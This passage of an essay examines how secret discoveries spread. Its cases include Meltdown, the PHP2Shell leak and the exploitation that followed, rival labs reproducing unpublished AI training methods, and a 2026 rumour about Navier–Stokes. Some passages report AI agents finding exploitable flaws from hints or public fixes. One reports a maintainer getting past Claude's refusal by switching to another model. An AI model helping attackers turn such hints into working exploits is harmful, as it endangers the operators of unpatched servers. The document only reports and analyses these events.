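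An outsider might well have found Meltdown in 2018 even if Linux had kept its code private. Intel's processors had contained the flaw for many years before Horn found it, yet teams at Graz and at the German company Cyberus Technology both found it within months of him. Another researcher, Anders Fogh, had published an unsuccessful attempt at a very similar attack in July 2017.

### Probes within ten minutes

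Bosman needed years of experience to use the clues about Meltdown. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and core maintainer of the programming language OCaml, described how AI agents can now do some of this work (quoted in Willison). Somebody had shared a fix for a security flaw in an OCaml project so that other developers could discuss it. This stage usually takes a few days, with a release in a week or two. Within about ten minutes of the fix being shared, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that tried to exploit the flaw.

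Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were watching public code for fixes. He then tried to find the flaw himself, and reported that his own agents could do it "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (also quoted in Schneier 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. He pointed out that an attacker could have done the same well before the fix was public.

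Schneier summarised this as showing that a "mere rumor" is enough for an AI agent to find an exploit, which goes slightly further than the evidence. The people behind the probes didn't have to rely on a rumour, because the fix was public and contained much of the method. Requests of that general type are also a common form of automated attack, so some might have arrived that day anyway, although a maintainer would probably know what his website's normal traffic looked like.

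Madhavapeddy's own test comes closer to a pure hint, since he gave his agents only a rough description. However, he already knew the answer, and such a description can easily reveal more than intended. He also doesn't seem to have run the agents on the same code with no description at all. If they would have found the flaw anyway, the hint saved them little work. This comparison would take few resources to run on old flaws, provided that the model hadn't learned about them in training, and it would be close to the missing experiment on whether knowing that a solution exists helps.

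### How PHP2Shell stayed secret for ten weeks

The largest test so far came two months later, when news of two critical flaws in PHP, called PHP2Shell, leaked before the fix was ready. Under the right conditions, either flaw could let an attacker run programs on someone else's web server.

PHP's own developers had missed their chance to fix the more serious flaw. The PHP Foundation says one of them noticed the first signs in 2024 while fixing something else. The security team suspected that an attack might be possible but couldn't find a way to carry one out. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, the team made decisions by consensus, and the work stalled and restarted for months.

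On 30 July 2026 Calif, a security firm, began to examine PHP as part of an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. Twelve days later it reported a working attack. Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation recalled in an interview (Barnes 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*) that Calif asked for an urgent meeting and showed a small working demonstration. The fix became the Foundation's top security priority that day, much as the atomic programme became a top priority for the Soviet Union after Hiroshima.

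OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw on the same day as Calif, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists affected versions back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012, so the flaw had existed for about 14 years before three organisations reported it within two weeks. The PHP Foundation describes OpenAI's discovery as independent, whereas Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, says that OpenAI and Wiz verified Calif's finding. Even if the Foundation is right, Calif was working in OpenAI's programme, which gave projects access to OpenAI's restricted security models, and teams using the same tools on the same target are much more likely to find the same flaw at about the same time.

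Those who knew about the flaw then had to tell many organisations while keeping it secret from everyone else. The PHP project publishes source code, but most users get PHP through other organisations, such as cloud companies and the makers of Linux distributions, and each of these needed time to prepare its own version. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, reports an estimate of close to 100 vendors. If each had only a 1 per cent chance of revealing something, the chance that at least one would was 63 per cent.

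The embargo held from 11 August until the middle of October. Different kinds of information then escaped in the space of a few days.

| Date (UTC) | What got out | Who received it | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Word that "something was coming in PHP" | Chainguard, a security company | Hint of existence |
| 19–20 October | Rumours, then the flaws' catalogue numbers | The public | Hint of existence |
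| 20 October | Calif's video of a working attack, with some details | The public | Proof of feasibility and part of the content |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard's copies of PHP with the fix included | The public | Content leak |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | Official fixes and technical advice | The public | Planned disclosure |

Some leaks were accidental. Calif published its video by mistake and deleted it, but copies kept circulating. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the person behind an early leak said they hadn't known about any restrictions. The PHP Foundation responded by moving the official release from 22 to 21 October. It couldn't release any earlier because distributors were still preparing their versions.

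### What Chainguard found in one night

The clearest report of someone using an AI model to turn a bare hint into a result comes from Chainguard. Barnes relays the account of the company's chief executive, Dan Lorenc. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard ran a frontier AI model with the company's own tools and a basic instruction to look for bad flaws in PHP, and found the problem. It received the full details the next day and confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report.

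If this is accurate, the hint contained no method and hardly any direction beyond the name of the language. It was still very useful, because Chainguard learned from it where to search and that a search would probably succeed. Suppose a company could examine any of 1,000 important programs, one each night. Without a hint, it would take 500 nights on average to reach the right one, and it might well move on from it too soon. With the hint, it would start there on the first night.

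Lorenc had a reason to stress how easy the search was. Chainguard released its fixed copies of PHP more than six hours before the agreed time, and he defended this partly by arguing that attackers could find the flaw as easily as his company had. But Chainguard is a security firm with specialised tools. A model might also have found the flaw that night without being told anything, since Calif and OpenAI had both found it in August with no hint except that PHP was worth auditing. Still, using a strong model evidently didn't guarantee the discovery, since the PHP Foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year and, by its own account, understood the full danger only in August.

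The aftermath of the public leak suggests that a hint was less useful to most people than to Chainguard. The catalogue numbers began to circulate at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, roughly 23 hours before the official release, and Calif's video revealed more. Many people with access to AI models now knew that PHP had a critical flaw. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the PHP Foundation watched several supposed attack programs spread that evening and found none that worked. Dusch told Barnes that some of those he checked succeeded only against a specially modified copy of PHP.

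Someone may still have succeeded, because a criminal or a spy with a working attack would have kept it private. But the fakes show how unreliable a public rumour of success can be. In terms of the earlier calculation, the probability that someone with nothing would claim a working attack was high that night, so each new claim was weak evidence.

Chainguard's early release was a different kind of leak, because anyone could look for the change by comparing the fixed copies with the old ones. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Dusch said people can now turn a fix into an attack much faster, even without the source code.

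It is hard to find any damage that this leak caused. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a record from a company that runs decoy servers to attract attackers, dates the first related activity to 08:36 UTC, 55 minutes after Chainguard's release. The visitor was running a scanner labelled with the flaw's nickname and catalogue number. Although the timing looks suspicious, somebody could have written that label without looking at Chainguard's copies, because the number had been public since the previous afternoon.

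### When exploitation began

Reports of when attackers started to use the flaws differ by more than a week, mostly because people used "exploitation" variously to mean looking for vulnerable servers, sending an attack that fails, breaking into a decoy, or breaking into a real victim.

Amazon gives the earliest date for the attacks. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, both report that they began four days before the fixes, and Arghire describes the activity on 17 October as "initial attempts". Companies with decoy servers saw nothing until later. OffSeq recorded requests that may have been attacks at 21:57 on 20 October, and the first clear attempts at 16:21 on 21 October, after the official release. Its servers had not recorded a telltale feature of those clear attempts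 in the six weeks before 20 October.

These records don't necessarily conflict. OffSeq has few decoys, and GreyNoise's totals start on 21 October. Amazon hosts a large share of the world's websites, so it would be more likely to notice a few early attempts. Attempts therefore probably began on 17 October, on a small scale. The public rumours can't have caused them, because the rumours hadn't started yet. Somebody may have leaked the secret privately, or another group may have found the flaw independently. Some of the traffic might also have come from people covered by the embargo, since Chainguard was among those testing the fixes that day.

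Lorenc and the PHP Foundation disagree about whether any attack succeeded before the release. Lorenc said that several security companies had confirmed exploits in the wild by the night of 20 October. Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, replied that those companies had reported only "people probing, trying to exploit", and that nobody had reported a successful attack by the time of the release. Independent evidence favours Adermann. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) found that the reports available at 19:00 UTC on 21 October, five hours after the release, did not confirm any break-ins.

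Successful attacks came within a week. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* covers the first confirmed cases, in which attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys by 26 October. That day, the US cybersecurity agency added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, though the list includes flaws that attackers have only tried to exploit. GreyNoise saw the first break-in on its own decoys on 28 October. The same day, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported real victims, with 24 compromised firewalls in four countries.

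By 28 October, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts and two successful break-ins, both from the same address. These counts don't give a true success rate, because only some of GreyNoise's decoys were vulnerable. But the gap between attempts and break-ins explains how one headline could describe attacks in the millions while another said that mass attacks hadn't arrived.

Attackers therefore most likely made a few attempts from 17 October and many more on 21 October, then succeeded some days after the fix was public. By then they could study the official explanation and the fixed code, so their success is little evidence of how useful the earlier rumours were. The rumours may have helped defenders more. Many organisations took their websites offline on 21 October while they waited for the fix, which they could do without knowing how the attack worked.

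In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). News of the first two had given people a reason to search the same code for more. But the security firm Trail of Bits was already auditing PHP when the news broke, so some of the seven might have been found just as soon if the embargo had held.

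## How rivals have matched AI labs' unpublished methods

AI companies often show what a new model can do without explaining how they trained it. Rivals then have to work out the method themselves. Unlike a hacker who needs only a laptop, they also need large resources, as a country building a nuclear bomb does, in their case a great deal of computing power (compute).

### GPT-3 and its imitators

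In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors. The paper explained most of the ideas behind the model, but OpenAI kept the model and its training software private. Ben Cottier later studied GPT-3 and eight similar models. According to *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' summary of his findings, DeepMind had built a better model, Gopher, within seven months. The first successful deliberate copy, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months.

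DeepMind didn't publish its Gopher paper until December 2021, so someone who knew only the publication dates would have put OpenAI's lead at about a year and a half.

DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and compute to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier concluded that they mainly lacked knowledge of how useful it would be and how predictably language models improve as they grow. They gained that knowledge from GPT-3, much as Wiener would have expected. For most other groups, the main obstacle was compute, followed by engineering skill. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 with free compute from a cloud company but had not succeeded by the time Cottier wrote.

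Cottier's best guess in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) was also that the news of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90 per cent range of 1 to 18 months. Few people have tried to estimate this effect. Cottier couldn't tell whether the time saved came from inside information, from OpenAI's paper or from the excitement that followed, which grew most when people began posting demonstrations of GPT-3 some time after the paper came out.

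DeepMind would probably have built a model like GPT-3 even without OpenAI's example. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher there, told Cottier that colleagues had started work on larger language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The bombing of Hiroshima gave the Soviet atomic bomb programme a similar push.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

In late 2020 DeepMind entered a system called AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and won easily. It outlined the design at the contest's conference but didn't publish a full paper for months. David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had come second, wanted to know whether people outside a leading AI company could do as well. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track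 neural network*, list five features that DeepMind had disclosed:

- The network started from lists of related protein sequences, instead of statistics that earlier systems had calculated from such lists.
- It used attention, a technique that is good at relating distant parts of a protein to each other.
- It passed information back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequence and one for a map of the distances between parts of the protein.
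- It then adjusted the positions of the atoms directly, with a component that gives consistent answers however the protein is turned.
- Training improved all the stages together, working back from errors in the final structure.

DeepMind had therefore revealed that the result was possible, the direction it had taken, and part of its method. The Washington group still didn't know exactly how the network was arranged, how DeepMind had scored errors during training, or what other training techniques it had used. The group tried many ways of passing information between the network's parts. A version with two tracks did considerably better than the group's contest entries. The group then added a third track, which worked on the three-dimensional structure alongside the other two, and called the result RoseTTAFold. AlphaFold 2 worked on the structure only after the other tracks had finished, so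 the group had developed DeepMind's idea as well as copying it.

RoseTTAFold entered an automated public test on 15 May 2021, about five and a half months after the contest. Over the next five weeks, RoseTTAFold beat every other system in the test on 69 medium and hard proteins. DeepMind published its full method on 15 July, the same day as Baek and colleagues' paper, so Baek's group had a working system at least two months before the details of DeepMind's method were public.

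RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. On the contest's proteins, it scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90. (Epoch AI read both figures off a chart for *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).) The missing details may explain some of the difference, and so may the hardware. Baek and colleagues didn't have enough computer memory to train on large proteins whole, so they trained on pieces. DeepMind also reported using several processors for days on a single prediction, whereas RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes after an initial search for related sequences.

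This is good evidence that an expert group can turn an outline into a working system within months. It is weaker evidence of what rivals can do when they know only that another team has succeeded, because Baker's group had the outline as well as the contest scores.

### OpenAI's o1 and the models that followed

OpenAI disclosed less about o1. It released a preview on 12 September 2024 and described o1 as a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. It didn't explain the training procedure, and it showed users only a summary of the model's steps.

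Rivals had some clues before OpenAI released o1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) mentions an OpenAI paper on rewarding a model for each correct step, and the company's hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for AI that plays poker. By mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more computing time to answer a question. The release of o1 confirmed that this general approach was worth a large investment.

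Some of the clues may have been misleading. Many outsiders guessed that o1 depended on rewards for individual steps, or on a search through branching lines of reasoning like a chess program's. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it had tried both without success. Its model, R1, learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers on problems a computer could check. OpenAI has not published its method, so it may have succeeded with one of the approaches that failed for DeepSeek.

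Attempts to replicate o1 appeared quickly. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published its first progress report in October 2024. In November it reported that it had used distillation, training a model on o1's outputs, to beat o1-preview on a difficult mathematics test. DeepSeek also released an early version of its model that month, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1 and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi k1.5. Both companies published papers on their methods, and DeepSeek also let anyone download R1. In *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and it's implications for Generative AI*, Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) attribute the abilities of R1 and similar Chinese models to reinforcement learning, clever engineering and a design that uses only part of the network at a time.

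R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.2 for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December. It scored 71.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against o1's 75.7. *On DeepSeek's r1* judged it "a notch below o1" overall. Cloutier and colleagues found a larger gap of 12.1 points, on a scale where the best model of the period scores 100. By their measure, open models did not catch up until an improved R1 came out in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

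### What Chen and Altman said

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek after R1 came out. In a post reproduced in the LessWrong article *DeepSeek*, he said the company's paper showed that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen knew how o1 worked and had little reason to flatter a competitor, so his statement is good evidence that the methods overlapped. But he was judging from the paper, which couldn't show everything that had influenced DeepSeek. The company also knew that o1 existed, so R1 was not an independent rediscovery in the strict sense, even if DeepSeek worked out the method alone.

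On 27 December 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works", and extremely hard to do something new and risky without knowing whether it will work. This is close to Wiener's argument about the atomic bomb, but Altman may have meant that rivals were copying OpenAI's outputs, not that they were learning from its success. He wrote before R1 appeared and just after DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary language model that sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* (2024) described the remark as an apparent dig at DeepSeek and other competitors.

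DeepSeek published GRPO, the reinforcement learning technique it later used to train R1, in February 2024, before o1 came out. It might therefore have produced a reasoning model in 2025 without any news from OpenAI, although o1 gave it a strong reason to put more people and machines on the problem.

Another follower may have been much faster. Epoch AI's essay relays a word-of-mouth account that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning approach within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025. If the account is right, the gap of more than five months between the two companies' releases greatly overstates the lag. However, OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so counting from the announcement probably understates its lead. GPT-4, for example, finished training 218 days before its release,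 according to Cloutier and colleagues.

### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi

A more recent case involves agents, models that carry out long tasks such as writing software or doing research. Cloutier and colleagues date the start of reliable agents to the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic sold access to the model but kept its training method private. Competitors could see what the agent did, but they still had to work out how to train a model to keep working through a long task without going wrong.

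Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests after 4.8 months. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models have taken about half as long to catch up in each new period of AI development as in the one before. But they have only three periods to compare, and the result depends on which model they start from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and with GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the time to catch up fell only from 8.5 months to 6.

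A model can outscore another on tests and still be less useful at work. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, may score higher on their tests. One reason for such differences is that developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, and beat the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30.

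### How much distillation explains

OpenAI offered another explanation for DeepSeek's success in late January 2025, suggesting that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of this. Value the Markets' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* notes that neither had disclosed specific evidence of theft. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned from examples generated by other models, in documents released with a peer-reviewed paper on R1, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

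OpenAI made distillation harder by hiding o1's full reasoning, because rivals could collect only its answers and summaries of its reasoning. DeepSeek could still have used answers from OpenAI's other models. It built R1 on V3, which sometimes called itself ChatGPT. V3's training data therefore probably included some ChatGPT output, if only because so much of it was already on the web.

DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train smaller models, which shows how much distillation can transfer. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word), which is very little by the standards of the field. The table gives results that Epoch AI collected. Size is the number of parameters (adjustable values inside a model) that are active at one time.

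| Model | Size | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The larger distilled models kept most of R1's ability, while the smallest lost more than half. These results probably overstate what a rival could get from o1, because the company doing the distilling could see all of R1's reasoning.

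Distillation is a more serious possibility for Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.6. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. By a rough calculation in Epoch AI's essay, MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its smaller models. If Moonshot did something similar, some of K2.6's ability may come from Claude's answers. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that distillation contributed relatively little to the later K3, because that model was so strong.

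According to a guess in Epoch AI's essay, distillation can make up for part, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A model that only imitates another tends to do worse on tasks its training examples didn't cover. A company that wants strong reasoning also needs its own practice problems and reinforcement learning, so even if DeepSeek had used some of OpenAI's outputs, it would still have had to solve much of what OpenAI had solved.

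### Staff moves and cheaper training

A rival can also catch up without studying any particular competitor, because training gets cheaper for everybody. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The "access effect" is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that the same spending buys a better model.

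Together, these effects let a company with a large budget keep discovering new abilities first, while others reach each one later. Followers catch up completely only if the leader runs out of useful improvements. Meta's copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, shows the access effect. Cottier estimated that its final training run cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3. Some of the saving came from newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient.

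Pilz and colleagues first assumed that everyone benefits equally from better methods, then considered what happens when leading companies stop publishing them. They said these advances would then spread "only through leaks or parallel innovation", and added in a footnote that employees changing companies had become the main route. They gave no data on how often this happened. They also didn't distinguish rivals who make the same discovery by coincidence from those who make it because they have seen that it is possible.

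Staff moves are a more likely explanation for some companies than for others. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the two companies are close to each other in San Francisco, so an informal tip could help explain a two-week replication of o1. DeepSeek had fewer such connections. Epoch AI points out in its essay that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek. DeepSeek is therefore less likely to have hired people who knew how o1 worked, but a few words from a friend could have been enough, as Feoktistov thought about the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

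### Is there a "secret sauce"?

If leading companies owed their position mainly to secret methods, their models should do much better than others trained with the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated how much each score owed to four things:

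- **Scale:** the amount of compute the developer used for training.
- **Shared progress:** improvements in efficiency that all developers had made by that date.
- **Secret sauce:** the developer's usual advantage over others using the same compute.
- **Model effects:** whatever was left over, such as an unusually good or bad training run.

Scale accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models. The leading model at the end of the period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the leading model at the beginning, Meta's Llama 2 70B. Its score was 84.6 per cent, against 30.2. On the statistical scale that Mertens and colleagues used, the total improvement was 2.5 points. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and secret sauce only 0.3, while GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it used its compute inefficiently. (The parts don't add up exactly because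 of rounding.)

Developers' unpublished methods mattered more for small models than for large ones. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same score. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and release date, the most efficient tenth of major developers' models were at least 41 times as compute-efficient as the least efficient tenth.

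These results suggest that a company can't reach the frontier just by learning a rival's methods, because it also needs enough compute. That supports Spedding more than Wiener, although Spedding had know-how in mind, and a company can buy compute. For several reasons, though, the results don't show that the leading labs have few valuable secrets.

Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of the compute behind many closed models, though they got similar results when they left those models out. Their efficiency estimates for the most secretive companies are also very imprecise. OpenAI appears to have used compute about ten times as efficiently as small developers, but the margin of error is so wide that it might have had no advantage.

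Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while reasoning. Reasoning was arguably the most important new method of the period, so the study excludes the best example of a valuable secret. When they added the ten reasoning models to their data, scale became less important at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

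Finally, if one company discovers a better training method and everybody else works it out within six months, most of the benefit appears in these figures as shared progress. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, but the study can't show how much of that came from published papers and how much from methods that somebody had tried to keep private.

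Epoch AI's essay estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much compute for R1 as OpenAI did for o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. At the rate Mertens and colleagues found, shared progress would take nearly two years to cut the compute required to a tenth, but DeepSeek needed four months. Unless the estimate for o1 is badly wrong, shared progress can't explain the difference, and DeepSeek must have had efficient methods of its own or have learned something from o1.

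### How far behind are open models?

Researchers most often measure the lag for open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them. The most recent overall estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

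The test favors open models because it counts a statistical near-tie as a match. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results for particular skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports figures from the UK government's AI institute. *How far behind are open models?* compares tests with public questions to tests with private ones.

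| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | Finding and exploiting software flaws, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Semafor | Finding and exploiting software flaws, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
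| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

Open models do relatively badly on private tests, probably because their developers have trained them harder on public ones. The estimates also leave out unreleased models, including those behind some of the recent AI-produced proofs. Open models therefore lag behind the best model in existence by more than any of these figures.

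Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

### Why a short lag doesn't prove inference

Rivals could trail the leader by as little as four months without learning anything from it. Suppose two companies read the same published research and improve at the same speed, but the second always gets its chips four months after the first. The second company will always be four months behind, even if neither has heard of the other.

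A very short lag can suggest that the follower started before the leader's announcement. According to Epoch AI's essay, a company that knew a new method on the day of a release might still need about three months to train a model with it. A company that matched a new model in four months would have had only one month to work out the method, run experiments and prepare the data. More likely, it had already started, perhaps because of published research, an earlier rumour or its own ideas. News of the leader's success could still have persuaded it to continue or to spend more.

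Changes in the lag are more informative than its average length. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading lab introduces a new kind of model and moves ahead, then others work out the main advances and catch up. This cycle would occur if rivals learned from visible results, but also if they used distillation to copy the new product's outputs.

o1 is better evidence than Opus 4.5 that rivals infer methods, because OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked but hid the outputs that would have been most useful for distillation. *How far behind are open models?* nevertheless found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out. DeepSeek's earlier work on reinforcement learning partly explains the small gap, and probably also explains why DeepSeek could use the news about o1 so quickly.

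## Rumours and AI-driven mathematics in 2026

DeepSeek took about four months to match o1, and training must have taken much of that time. A company that already has a strong model can respond to news about a mathematical problem much faster, by running the model on it the same day. OpenAI did this in September 2026 after hearing a rumour that was wrong in almost every detail. Within a week the company had solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and it then had to answer suspicions that it had used more than a rumour.

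### The forced route

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep moving smoothly, or whether part of it can speed up without limit in a finite time (a "blowup"). In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid with no viscosity, or internal friction.

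Both sets of equations can include a term for an outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. In a "forced" problem, the mathematician may design this force to make the fluid blow up, while in an unforced problem the fluid has to blow up without one. The prize problem allows only a smooth force, with no jumps or sharp corners.

The official prize problem accepts any of four answers. Options A and B would prove that the motion always stays smooth, while C and D, which allow a force, would prove that it can break down. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts leave the force out when they state the problem because they assumed it made no difference. Some may therefore see a forced solution as a loophole.

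Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, focused on the force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they stack infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the combination blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the forces can add up to a rough one. By 2023 they had produced a blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth.

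Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up this approach about a year before the rumour, in what they describe as a private collaboration. They used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. A week later they had checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. The AI-written proof was almost unreadable, so they kept it private while they tried to make it understandable to other mathematicians.

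### How the rumour changed

The rumour greatly exaggerated the result. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, tried to trace it, and eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* collects his posts with others from that week. Glazer first heard, third-hand from an OpenAI employee, that Anthropic had solved a Millennium Prize problem. A friend at OpenAI then told him Anthropic had solved two. A mathematics professor had heard that the problem was the Hodge conjecture, which concerns geometry, rather than Navier–Stokes. None of the people spreading the rumour at OpenAI could trace it to anyone outside the company.

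Glazer later learned that in the original version of the rumour, Anthropic's model, Claude, had proved both Navier–Stokes and Hodge "true". For Navier–Stokes, this would mean that fluids always stay smooth. In fact, Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved neither problem, the fluids they studied blew up instead of staying smooth, and Anthropic was not officially involved.

A coincidence made the rumour more believable. On 3 September the mathematician Terence Tao published a series of posts about how an AI solution to a famous problem could harm a field, and he used Navier–Stokes as his example. He then had to explain that he knew of no significant development. A commentator's "prediction" that Claude had solved the problem got 3.4 million views, although the commentator had no independent information either.

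### The 88 hours

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August and had seen a sharp improvement in its mathematics. It set the model to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others.

Many copies of the model worked at once as agents, in groups whose members could exchange messages, run programs and read a stored copy of the web. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI suggested options A and B to some groups and C and D to others. It also assigned some easier problems, including a blowup for the Euler equations without any force. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

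OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. It moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and switched them to a newer version of the model. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, it completed a proof that a smooth force acting on a fluid initially at rest can create a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit.

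| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain the forced Euler blowup | |
| 22 August | Finish checking it in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training the new model |
| 1 September | | Hears the rumour and begins its effort |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to OpenAI | |
| 5 September | | Solves Navier–Stokes |
| 6 September | Learn of OpenAI's result | Finishes checking it in Lean and contacts the pair |
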